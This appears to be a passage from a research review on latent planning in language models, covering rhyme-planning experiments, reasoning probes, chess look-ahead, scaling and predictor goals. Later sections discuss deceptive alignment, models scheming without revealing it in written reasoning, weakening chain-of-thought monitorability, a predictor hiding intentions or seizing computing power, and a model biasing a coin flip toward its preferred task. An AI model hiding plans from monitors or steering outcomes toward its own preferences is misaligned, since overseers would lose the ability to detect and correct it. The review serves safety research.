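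### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known causal evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by researchers at Anthropic. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to complete a rhyming couplet that began, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

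"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how the model arrived at "rabbit". Features for the sound of "grab it" were active at the end of the first line. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, these activated features for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped produce the final word.

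To check that this described the real model, the researchers changed the features and let the model continue. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted features for "green", taken from another poem, it ended the line with "green" even though that didn't rhyme. The intervention changed the final word only when they applied it at the line break.

The words before the rhyme changed as well. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable, leading to "like a starving rabbit". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a sentence that fit "habit" instead of a comparison. The experiment therefore meets both conditions, because one representation affected both the last word and the words leading up to it.

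The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. This figure counts only the last word, so it measures forward planning. Some lines led up to the new ending, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which followed a first line about moonlight. But a poem about a chatbot continued "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing leads up to the colour.

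The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. The result is good evidence that one model can plan a line of verse, but we can't tell from it how often the model does so.

### Rhyme planning in open models

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude because its parameters are private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler test in *What's the Plan?* and applied it to 23 open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations over first lines ending in each rhyme, subtracted the first rhyme's average from the second's, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They then steered the model toward the second rhyme by adding the resulting vector to its activations at a single token near the end of a first line. In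 most models, steered couplets ended in the second rhyme about as often as unsteered couplets ended in the correct one.

For example, given a first line ending with "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on, well before the rhyme.

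Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in a line led to the rhyme. They deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the models fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. Given steered lines, the models supplied the new rhyme at close to the same rate. A similar experiment on questions changed whether the models wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

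Steering can change a model's rhyme without showing when the model chose it. In all 23 models, steering worked at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. Changing that word's representation is rather like changing the word itself, so steering there could work even if the model didn't use the word until it had nearly finished the second line and needed a rhyme. Steering at the line break, where Claude's plan appeared, had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

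Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the rhyme information that probes can read. Their probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They then replaced the activations there with activations from a couplet with another rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. The replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept using the rhyme word itself rather than the copy of the information at the line break. The estimate for Gemma is rough, since it comes from five pairs of prompts and ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, but the contrast with the other two models is clear.

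Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 plans its rhymes less than Claude does. The model begins the second line mostly without taking its ending into account. A few words before the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line activate and direct attention back to the first line's rhyme, which the model then uses to choose its last word. Steering the rhyme changed some of the words leading up to the last one, but the new words did not make it easier to end on the new rhyme, so the experiment gave little evidence of backward planning.

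This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues, who found some backward planning in Qwen models too, but the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose its last word, which could have masked a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test could detect a weaker effect. Qwen models may therefore shape their lines slightly towards a rhyme without planning the whole line around it.

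### Planning during written reasoning

Verse gives a model an unusually clear target to plan toward. To look for planning in more practical tasks, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They used two models and 12 tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. One model was Qwen3-32B, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning to make its reasoning shorter and more decisive. They expected this second model to show roughly the most planning one could hope to find.

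The Tele-Lens method trains a small network to predict, from a single activation vector, the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. If a model had planned its reasoning in advance, the network should be able to predict at least some of this from early activations.

In the Parity task, the model goes through a list, counting how often a particular digit appears, and decides whether the total is even or odd. Until the last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.5, no better than chance. Immediately after the model counted the last digit, this rose to 0.97 in the specially trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. In another task, the model had to say whether two points in a network were connected, and the probe could detect the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

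On easier questions, which tested common sense and general knowledge, probes could often guess the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But on almost every task, these guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret the signal as a rough impression of the answer, without worked-out steps for reaching it. The signal could still save computation. Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning on the 16% of common-sense questions and 12% of general-knowledge questions with the strongest signal, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

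The probes for upcoming tokens also showed a short horizon. In the specially trained model, the true token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell after that. Accuracy stayed high further ahead in tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. The counting problem applies here too, because a probe can predict repetitive text that the model hasn't planned.

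The probe's predictions of reasoning length had a similar weakness. They were good for Parity, where the length depends on the size of the list in the prompt, but poor for the network task, where it depends on the path between two points. This is also a reason to doubt Dong and colleagues' result on response length, since a prompt may indicate how long the answer needs to be.

Tele-Lens does not meet the causal standard, because Xu and colleagues did not change the activations and observe the effect on the reasoning. This limitation matters most for positive results, such as the early signals on easy questions. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that a model has no plan, because the plan may be spread over several tokens or stored in a form the probe cannot read. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, for example, probes gave no clear picture of long-range planning, but a statistical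 comparison of earlier and later activations revealed some structure.

Having a plan to find an answer is different from knowing the answer. Someone counting votes may intend from the start to go through the whole pile and announce the winner, without knowing who it will be. The Parity result shows that the model had not worked out the answer before writing its count. The models also did little better than chance on this task without written reasoning, which supports this conclusion. But the Parity result cannot rule out that the model represented the procedure it was going to follow.

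Other work also suggests a short planning horizon. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models generate sequences of random samples and found that information about future samples fell off sharply with distance. As a sequence grew, later samples became much easier to predict from activations. The paper attributes this to the models following an inferred plan more closely, though a probe would also do better on any sequence that settled into a pattern. Ma and Rui found that in ordinary text, their probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies by eight tokens ahead. The probes did much better at predicting the rhyme word in couplets from the line break, also about eight tokens ahead, which suggests that models represent distant words mainly when the text requires it.

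### Look-ahead in a chess network

Planning is easier to see in chess because researchers can calculate which future moves matter. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They left out the program's separate search through possible games and used only its neural network, which takes one position and outputs probabilities for the next move. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token.

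The study used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. The network does not output this third move, so it would not need to represent the move if it relied only on how the current position looks.

Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. Replacing them on the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's square and the square where the two positions differed, the most sensitive other square in each puzzle gave an average reduction of 0.55. They also found a part of the attention mechanism that passes information from the third move's square to the first's. Blocking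 that single connection reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe on the network's activations identified the third move with 92% accuracy.

The evidence here is causal, and the look-ahead resembles backward planning because a future move influences the present one. Forward planning is harder to assess because the network analyses every position afresh, rather than storing a third move to play later. The network is like the contestant who looks ten moves ahead only to name the next one, so this kind of look-ahead is compatible with value myopia.

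*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles. It found some look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, though the signal was weak at the seventh. The network also processed alternative lines of play. Together, the two studies show that a network can learn to look several moves ahead within a single forward pass. However, the effects varied a lot with the type of position, and both studies used puzzles with a single winning move, so neither shows that the network looks this far ahead in ordinary play. They also don't show that a language model does the same.

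### How far ahead the plans reach

The best causal evidence for planning in language models covers very short distances. Features representing the noun "accountant" affect the article immediately before it. A planned rhyme can affect a line of about eight tokens, but only some models seem to plan it at the line break. During written reasoning, probes can usually predict a couple of tokens ahead and detect the answer to a hard problem only at the last step, even though Qwen3-32B's reasoning averaged more than 7,000 tokens.

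Arguments about deceptive alignment involve much longer horizons. The robot that pretends to want corner A has to look beyond its current run to runs after training has ended. In Carlsmith's example, a model could not gain from a takeover for at least six months, which is millions of times longer than the horizon of a line of verse. These arguments also depend on how far into the future a model's goals extend, whereas a planning horizon is how far ahead the model prepares internally, so a model could care about next year while working out only its next few words.

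A model with a short latent horizon could still plan further ahead by writing its plan down and reading it back. The latent horizon matters more for people who monitor that text. Hanna and Ameisen study latent planning partly because a model that could plan internally might scheme without revealing it in its written reasoning. They found little complex planning of this sort in Qwen-3. That is some reassurance about the models they tested, but all these experiments used either open language models with at most 72 billion parameters or Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024. The strongest models now are far more capable and may have longer latent horizons.

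## Does the planning horizon grow as models get larger?

Applying results from small models to the leading commercial ones requires knowing how latent planning changes with size. A larger model might plan in more situations, its plans might shape the text more reliably, or it might plan further ahead, but only the last of these would extend the planning horizon. So far, comparisons between models of different sizes show that planning becomes more common and more reliable in larger models, but give little evidence that larger models plan further ahead.

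### Articles, verbs and measure words

Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen-3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably chose between "a" and "an" to match the noun it was about to write. It chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models wrote "a" every time.

A similar test involving subtraction makes it unlikely that the small models simply failed to think of the right noun. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the correct continuation is "is 1". Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters could do the subtraction, but they mostly didn't use the answer to choose the verb one word earlier, and so produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". The models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters always chose the right verb.

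Mid-sized models had an unreliable version of the same mechanism. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters had far fewer active features for the planned noun when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". The largest model had many of these features active in both cases. Planning became more reliable with size here, but the planned noun was always the same distance away.

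The ability also varied between languages. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that depends on the noun after it, much as English speakers count cattle by the "head". When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the planned noun with those from another sentence, the measure word changed to match in about 20% of cases at the small end of the size range and 52% at the large end, though they had only ten sentences. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model predicted the feminine "la" in more than about 60% of the cases that required it. The models had few active features for the planned noun, and changing those features had little effect.

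### Rhyming without building a line around the rhyme

Couplets test planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme.

They then tried to change the rhyme by suppressing the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and amplifying the features for a sound from another couplet. The larger models ended the second line with the new sound about 40% of the time. This is moderate evidence of forward planning, given that these models often failed to rhyme even without interference.

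Hanna and Ameisen also tested for backward planning. For each couplet, they had two versions of the second line, one the model wrote normally and one it wrote while they steered it towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word of both and had the model fill it in, again steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had led up to that rhyme, the model should have found it more often after the steered line than after the original. Its success rate was about the same for both.

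The model also completed both lines without steering. It produced the original rhyme almost every time after the original words, but only about 60% of the time after the steered ones. Hanna and Ameisen had kept only couplets that the model rhymed successfully, which almost guaranteed a score near 100% after the original words. The gap therefore may not mean that the original words favoured the original rhyme.

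The largest models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, showed small signs of change. Their steered lines fitted the new rhyme slightly better than the original lines did, but the difference was too small to show clear backward planning.

### Steering towards a word in prose

In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a particular word that became active before the model wrote a short phrase ending in that word. For example, a feature for "night" was active before "in the night". These features might represent plans for a phrase, even if the model had no plan for the whole line.

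To test this, they amplified the features while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories that didn't call for those words. One story normally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it", but amplifying the "night" feature changed this to "She saw a cat in the night". Amplifying a "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

An output counted as a success if it contained the target word, made sense up to that point and included new words that prepared for it. Larger models wrote the target word more often and were better at preparing for it, but their outputs were no more coherent. Even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three requirements only about 10% of the time, and the results depended on how strongly the researchers amplified the feature. The experiment shows that a model can write towards a word when the feature is amplified,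 but it doesn't measure how often models do this without intervention.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal. They did not find a general planning mechanism that a model could apply to any text. A network has limited capacity, and training favours the skills that reduce its loss most. English text constantly requires a choice between "a" and "an" but seldom requires a rhyme, so a model may learn to plan for articles long before it learns to plan couplets. Backward planning should also develop later than forward planning, because the model must learn to prepare for a word as well as represent it, and the right preparation differs between kinds of text.

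Evidence from Gemma 2 9B, which belongs to another model family, supports this view. Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect of a planned rhyme in this model to two attention heads, components that copy information from one position to another. Changing only these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in the four couplets they examined. The same heads did little when the model planned the answer to a question, so the model seems to have learned the two skills separately.

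### A rhyme plan that appears at one size

Ma and Rui looked for a change in where models store information about a coming rhyme. They trained some probes on activations at the line break and others on activations at the first token of the second line, then compared how accurately each set predicted the rhyme word. If the line-break probes are much more accurate, it means the model concentrates information about the rhyme at the line break and does not carry it forward equally at every token.

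In the Gemma 3 family, this gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. The Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters had no clear gap, but the largest model in each family did.

Ma and Rui also ran their replacement test on every model, replacing all the activations at a single token and counting how often the second line switched to the other couplet's rhyme:

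| Family | Parameters (billions) | Switched after replacement at the first line's rhyme word | Switched after replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 85% | 67% |
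| Llama 3 | 1 | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 75% | 2% |

The steady rise for Qwen3 at the rhyme word is weak evidence of planning, because replacing all the activations there is nearly the same as replacing the word. That column mostly measures how well each model rhymes. At the line break, the effect does not rise gradually with model size. It is close to zero in every model except Gemma 3 27B, including the other Gemma models whose probes had already shown a gap.

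In Gemma 3 27B, the information that determines the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break about halfway through the network's 62 layers. Replacing activations at the rhyme word changes the rhyme until around layer 30, after which replacing them at the line break does. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads. When they changed only what those heads copied from the rhyme word to the line break, the rhyme switched in 57% of samples, close to the 63% they got by replacing all the line break's activations at the most effective layer. Changing what randomly chosen heads copied had no effect.

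Gemma 3 27B can plan a rhyme using either the line break or the rhyme word. Maar and colleagues blocked the model from reading one or both while it wrote the second line. It still planned well when they blocked only one, and did badly only when they blocked both.

Size alone does not explain which models use the line break, so something about their design or training must also matter. Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B and does not seem to use it, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B responded to steering at the line break in experiments by Maar and colleagues. Each percentage in the table is also based on only 100 outputs.

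Storing a rhyme at the line break does not by itself extend the planning horizon. The line break comes one or two tokens after the first line's rhyme word, so the planned rhyme is about eight tokens away from either. But it does mean the model has prepared the information before starting the second line, whereas a Qwen model looks it up near the end of that line.

### Why one study finds planning at 1 billion parameters

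Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning, their term for latent planning, as a universal mechanism present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They tested no smaller models, so their result does not establish the smallest size at which planning appears. The result also seems hard to reconcile with the limited planning that Hanna and Ameisen found in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

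Much of the disagreement is about how strong an effect must be to count as planning. In their fill-in test, Maar and colleagues counted any return to the original rhyme above chance as evidence of backward planning, estimating chance from how often the model produced words from other rhyming groups. A small model can pass this test with only a slight preference for the original rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen reserved their strongest claims for models that reliably chose the right word, but they also found planning features in small models that usually failed to do so. Both studies found weak planning in small models and stronger planning in larger ones.

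The studies also tested for different goals. Maar and colleagues mostly steered towards a whole group of rhymes, such as all words that rhyme with "light". A line can lead towards that group even if the model has not chosen a word. When they steered towards "light" or "night" specifically, the chance of getting that word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a particular word may emerge in larger models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which appeared to plan for "rabbit" itself, fits this suggestion, but Anthropic has not published that model's size.

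The steering methods also differed. Hanna and Ameisen had to find individual features for rhyming sounds, and their search missed many of them. Maar and colleagues avoided this search by steering with average differences in activations, and for each pair of rhymes they picked the layer and position where steering worked best. Their steering was more effective, so it was more likely to reveal a small influence on the earlier words. But it worked much less well in a few models that rhymed poorly, including the base version of Gemma 3 1B.

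### Does the plan start to matter earlier?

A model with a longer planning horizon should begin preparing for a rhyme sooner. To measure this, Maar and colleagues recorded where in the second line steering first changed the model's most likely token. They also recorded how many of the line's tokens it changed.

Steering changed a larger share of the tokens in larger models, but the first change came at a similar point in the line across model sizes. That point varied much less with size than the other measures did. This is the most direct evidence available on whether the planning horizon grows, and it suggests that larger models follow a rhyme plan more strongly but don't start on it much earlier.

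However, the rhyme in a couplet is only one line away, so the test might not distinguish a model that could plan 50 tokens ahead from one that could plan only eight. Among models that rhymed reliably, those that acted on the plan sooner did not necessarily rhyme better, and some wrote the rhyming word before the line had reached a natural end.

Hanna and Ameisen did find one result suggesting that the horizon grows with model size. They measured how many words the steered and original lines shared before they diverged. The lines diverged sooner than random variation between outputs would explain in the models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, but not in the two smallest models. This could mean that larger models plan from earlier in the line. However, the small models hardly responded to steering, and a stronger response would make the lines diverge sooner even if the horizon stayed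 the same.

In Qwen-3 models, short-range planning also seems to appear at smaller sizes than longer-range planning. Planning one word ahead to choose an article begins to appear at 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. Planning for phrases of a few words is only starting to appear at 14 billion, and planning a whole line around its rhyme has not clearly appeared at that size. If this pattern continued, larger models would plan further ahead. But the tasks also differ in difficulty and in how often they occur in training text, and either difference could explain the order.

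Maar and colleagues found signs of a slightly longer plan in Gemma 3 27B when they asked it how many objects were left after some were lost. On one question whose answer was 3, steering at the question mark made the model write "is" instead of "are" in 93% of its outputs and change the number to 1 in 58%. Adding "is" to the prompt without steering never produced a 1, so the steering must have changed more than the verb. But across all the questions with the answer 3, steering changed the number only 9% of the time. Since they ran this test only on their strongest model, it cannot show whether the ability grows with size.

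The myopia gap in the Pythia models also widened with size, but it measures how much accuracy depends on pre-caching, not how far ahead the models plan, and those experiments used sequences of only 64 tokens. No published comparison has varied both model size and the distance to the planned word over a wide range, so the horizon could be growing undetected.

If planning develops piecemeal, a model may also have no single planning horizon to extrapolate. A frontier model could plan far ahead in code, where a function may depend on a choice made hundreds of tokens earlier, and hardly at all in casual conversation. The trend in Qwen-3 is some reason to expect larger models to plan in more kinds of text, starting with those where planning is common in the training data and reduces the loss most. It is much weaker evidence about how far ahead they will plan.

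### Solving harder problems without writing out the steps

Two other trends in frontier models look like signs of a growing planning horizon. One is that models are getting better at solving problems without visible reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability improves as a model's perplexity after pretraining falls. Some changes to network design also improved this ability. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

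draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence that lower perplexity reliably brings this improvement. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

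A model can do difficult reasoning without writing out the steps or planning beyond the next token. For example, a model asked to multiply two numbers might do all the work internally and give the answer as its next token. Choosing a rhyme takes much less reasoning, but the choice has to affect text several tokens away. A model could therefore get much better at arithmetic without written steps while its planning horizon stayed the same.

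The trend still weakens any reassurance from small models. To form an elaborate internal plan, a model would have to look far enough ahead and also work out which steps lead to the intended result. A 14-billion-parameter model may fail to form such a plan because it cannot do enough reasoning internally, and frontier models are becoming less limited in this way. Parameter counts may also be a poor guide to this progress. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues tied the improvement to perplexity and network design, both of which developers can improve without making a model larger. draganover points to news reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of the same layers repeatedly. None of the experiments on Qwen, Gemma or Llama would show how that affects latent planning.

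### Completing longer tasks

The other trend is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls this length a time horizon, meaning the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

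A time horizon measures the amount of human work in a task, while a planning horizon measures how far ahead a model prepares internally. Suppose an agent has to repair a large program. It can run the tests, fix the first error and run the tests again. It can also write a plan at the start and reread it after each step. The job might take a person several days, yet the agent may never need to prepare more than the next few words internally, because the files, test results and notes record everything else. Time horizons could therefore keep growing even if latent plans never extended past the end of a sentence.

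No experiment has shown that latent plans get longer as agents complete longer tasks, so it would be a mistake to assume that the plans are lengthening as fast as the tasks.

The short latent horizons of models with 14 billion or 27 billion parameters do not limit what frontier agents can pursue. An agent with a harmful aim and a short latent horizon could still carry out a long plan, though it might have to write more of it down, where people could read it.

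## Does planning ahead in a text mean that a model has goals?

A model that picks "rabbit" before writing the line, then chooses words that lead to it, has a goal in a thin sense. But arguments about deceptive alignment require a preference about what happens later, strong enough that the model would accept a worse output now to satisfy it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use "agency" to mean roughly that a system prefers some future states to others, reasons about the consequences of its actions, and acts to bring about the states it prefers. The rhyme experiments show models choosing words because of where they lead within a line of verse, but they don't show that a model prefers anything about the text after that line.

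### Predicting a future and steering towards an easy one

Suppose a certain opening in human writing continues with word A 70% of the time and word B 30%. The text after A is hard to predict, so even the best possible predictor has a total loss of 20 on it. The text after B is formulaic, and the same predictor's total loss on it is 2. What probability should a model give to A?

In pretraining, the passages already exist. If the model gives A the probability q, its average loss is

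−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q) + 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 2

The last two terms add up to 14.6 for any q, because the model's answer doesn't change which passages are in the data. The other terms are smallest when q is 0.7. A model that shifted probability from there towards B would predict the first word worse without reducing the number of hard passages.

Now suppose the system writes the first word itself, drawing it from its own probabilities, and a person continues the passage in the usual way. If the system's score is its total loss on the resulting text, the average becomes

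−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + 20q + 2(1 − q)

Every term now depends on q, and the total is smallest when the system always writes B:

| Probability given to A | Average loss on existing human text | Average loss when the system writes the first word |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 10% | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| 0% | Infinite | 2.0 |

On existing text, the best policy is to predict accurately, but when the system writes the first word, it does best by steering towards text that is easy to predict. Part of the gain comes from certainty about the first word. A system that counted only its loss on that word could reduce the loss to zero by always writing A or always writing B, but it would have no reason to prefer B. A system has a reason to prefer B only if it can influence the text and also counts its later losses.

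*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) says, as part of its definition, that a purely predictive model makes each output the best prediction it can and does not choose early outputs to make later predictions easier. Pretraining seems to suit this kind of model because, as *Training goals for large language models* points out, a prediction about text that already exists cannot affect its own accuracy.

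Pre-caching does not change the result. It might make the model's estimate for A less accurate, say 66% or 73%, but pretraining would not reward an error in B's favour. The proposed test with the invented word "jrzxd" checks for this kind of bias towards easy text.

Reinforcement learning scores a model on its own output. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the outputs of models trained this way as having "a quality of steering" as well as prediction.

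### What a planned rhyme is for

Anticipating a rhyme helps a model predict the middle of a line, because the poet had the rhyme in mind when writing it. The simplest explanation for the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is that the planned word helps the model imitate a poem. The network performs the same kind of computation whether it is predicting an existing line or producing a new one, although planning looks more purposeful when the poem is new.

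The planning mechanisms also look too specialised to be a general drive towards later outcomes. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carry a planned rhyme do little when the model plans the answer to a question, and models seem to learn planning piecemeal. A model with such a drive would presumably use some of the same mechanisms across tasks. Researchers have compared only a few tasks in fairly small models, though, so they could have missed shared mechanisms.

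The 70/30 example suggests a more direct test. If poets ended a certain couplet with "rabbit" 60% of the time and "habit" 40% of the time, a faithful imitator would use the words in the same proportions, while a model that steered toward easily predicted text would overuse whichever word led to it. The rhyme experiments can't distinguish the two, because they tested whether changing a plan changes the line and didn't compare the model's choice of rhymes with poets'. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further after pretraining, which could have changed its preferences among rhymes.

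### Would a very good predictor start to strategise?

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that predictors may not stay harmless as they become more capable. A consequentialist here is a system that considers every available way of achieving its objective, including manipulating people or hacking the computer it runs on. A predictor already makes thousands of small decisions per second about which inputs to attend to and which computations to run, and training shapes all of them to improve its predictions. The essay argues that if the predictor later became able to seize more computing power, it would naturally use that ability to improve its predictions too.

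A commenter replied that gradient descent would have to build such a strategist gradually. An early version would sometimes wrongly conclude that training was over and give a worse prediction to influence something. This would immediately raise its loss, with no later gain to offset it, so training would weaken whatever part of the network was responsible.

The essay's author answered that the strategist might never make this mistake. While it was too weak to know any tricks, it would behave exactly like an ordinary predictor, and by the time it understood its situation, it could hide its intentions. The commenter pointed out that the same reasoning applies to a model that predicts perfectly in training and only crashes afterwards. Training doesn't rule out that model either, but that doesn't give us a reason to expect it.

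Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, add an argument from simplicity. An honest predictor estimates the probabilities and reports them. A predictor that maximises its score must also calculate which report would score highest. When predictions can't affect outcomes, honest reports already get the best score, so this extra calculation doesn't help in training and a network may never learn it.

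Yet Rubi and Johannes also describe long-term goals that would fit the same training data. A system that wanted to maximise its total accuracy over its lifetime would prefer a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that wanted to minimise its total error would prefer to answer no questions at all. Both would earn perfect scores in training but would afterwards try to change the world in opposite ways. The evidence from training therefore favours the view that a network is a plain predictor, but does not prove it.

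### The predictor and the characters it predicts

Even a predictor that doesn't care about future outcomes has to write about people who do. Marks and colleagues gave the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent David's ambition, but that doesn't mean the model shared it. The essay *the void* makes the same distinction by calling the language model a simulator and the character it simulates a simulacrum.

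A consequence-blind predictor can therefore write out a power-seeking character's actions. If the text so far describes an agent taking over a company's computers, the most probable next line may be another step in the takeover. The model would write that line because it is probable, just as it would write a villain's speech. The line would have no effect on the computers if it were part of a novel, but if software carried out each line as a command, the character's plan would have real effects. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a purely predictive model would never turn the world into a supercomputer to make better predictions, unless it were predicting an agent that would.

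The character may also look much further ahead than the network does. David's ambition spans months, but it is described in one sentence of the story, and the network can use that sentence in each forward pass to work out the next few words.

According to Marks and colleagues, the assistant that users talk to is also largely a character, which developers refine after pretraining. They describe several views of where its goal-directed behaviour comes from. On the "shoggoth" view, the network has alien aims and plays the assistant to serve them. On the "operating system" view, the network only simulates the character, and any goals belong to the character. On an intermediate view, the network learns a simple routing mechanism that switches between characters. The switching could serve an end that no character has, such as keeping users engaged.

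Some evidence counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. Outside conversations, such models usually complete text much as pretrained models do, with no sign of coherent aims of their own.

Another of their experiments resembles the choice between A and B. They wrote a user's message that offered the model one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and ended it just before the result. Heads led to a dice problem, a kind of task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails led to a harmful request it strongly disfavours. A good predictor should give each result about the same probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and heads and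 tails swapped, it favoured the result that led to the preferred task. The pretrained model it came from typically stayed near 50%.

Dumas, in *Clement Dumas's Shortform*, suggests that the assistant character is steering the text even outside its own turn. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may instead have acquired the assistant's preferences, or may have learned to predict stories in which the assistant gets what it wants. The result shows that training after pretraining can make a model more likely to predict a preferred continuation. It is weaker evidence that the model has a goal, because a learned association between the assistant and agreeable events could have the same effect without any planning.

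### Can a short-sighted system solve long-range problems?

People want advanced AI to solve problems that take months or years to solve, and critics of myopia doubt that a system could do this while caring only about its next output. Hubinger debated this with them on LessWrong in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021). He proposed building agents that care only about their next action but can still do everything people want from a powerful AI. One way would be for an agent to aim only to output what a trusted process would output, and that process could do the long-term planning. His example of such a process was HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

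Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, replied that this assumed away the hard part. His example was designing a microscopic machine that has to work in the world for hours or days. He argued that the work itself is far-sighted, so it doesn't matter whether the parts doing it are short-sighted, just as it doesn't matter that transistors have no model of the future. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, described this as a kind of conservation law, in which an AI whose plans reliably achieve chosen effects far in the future must have reasoned about those effects. Yudkowsky endorsed this version.

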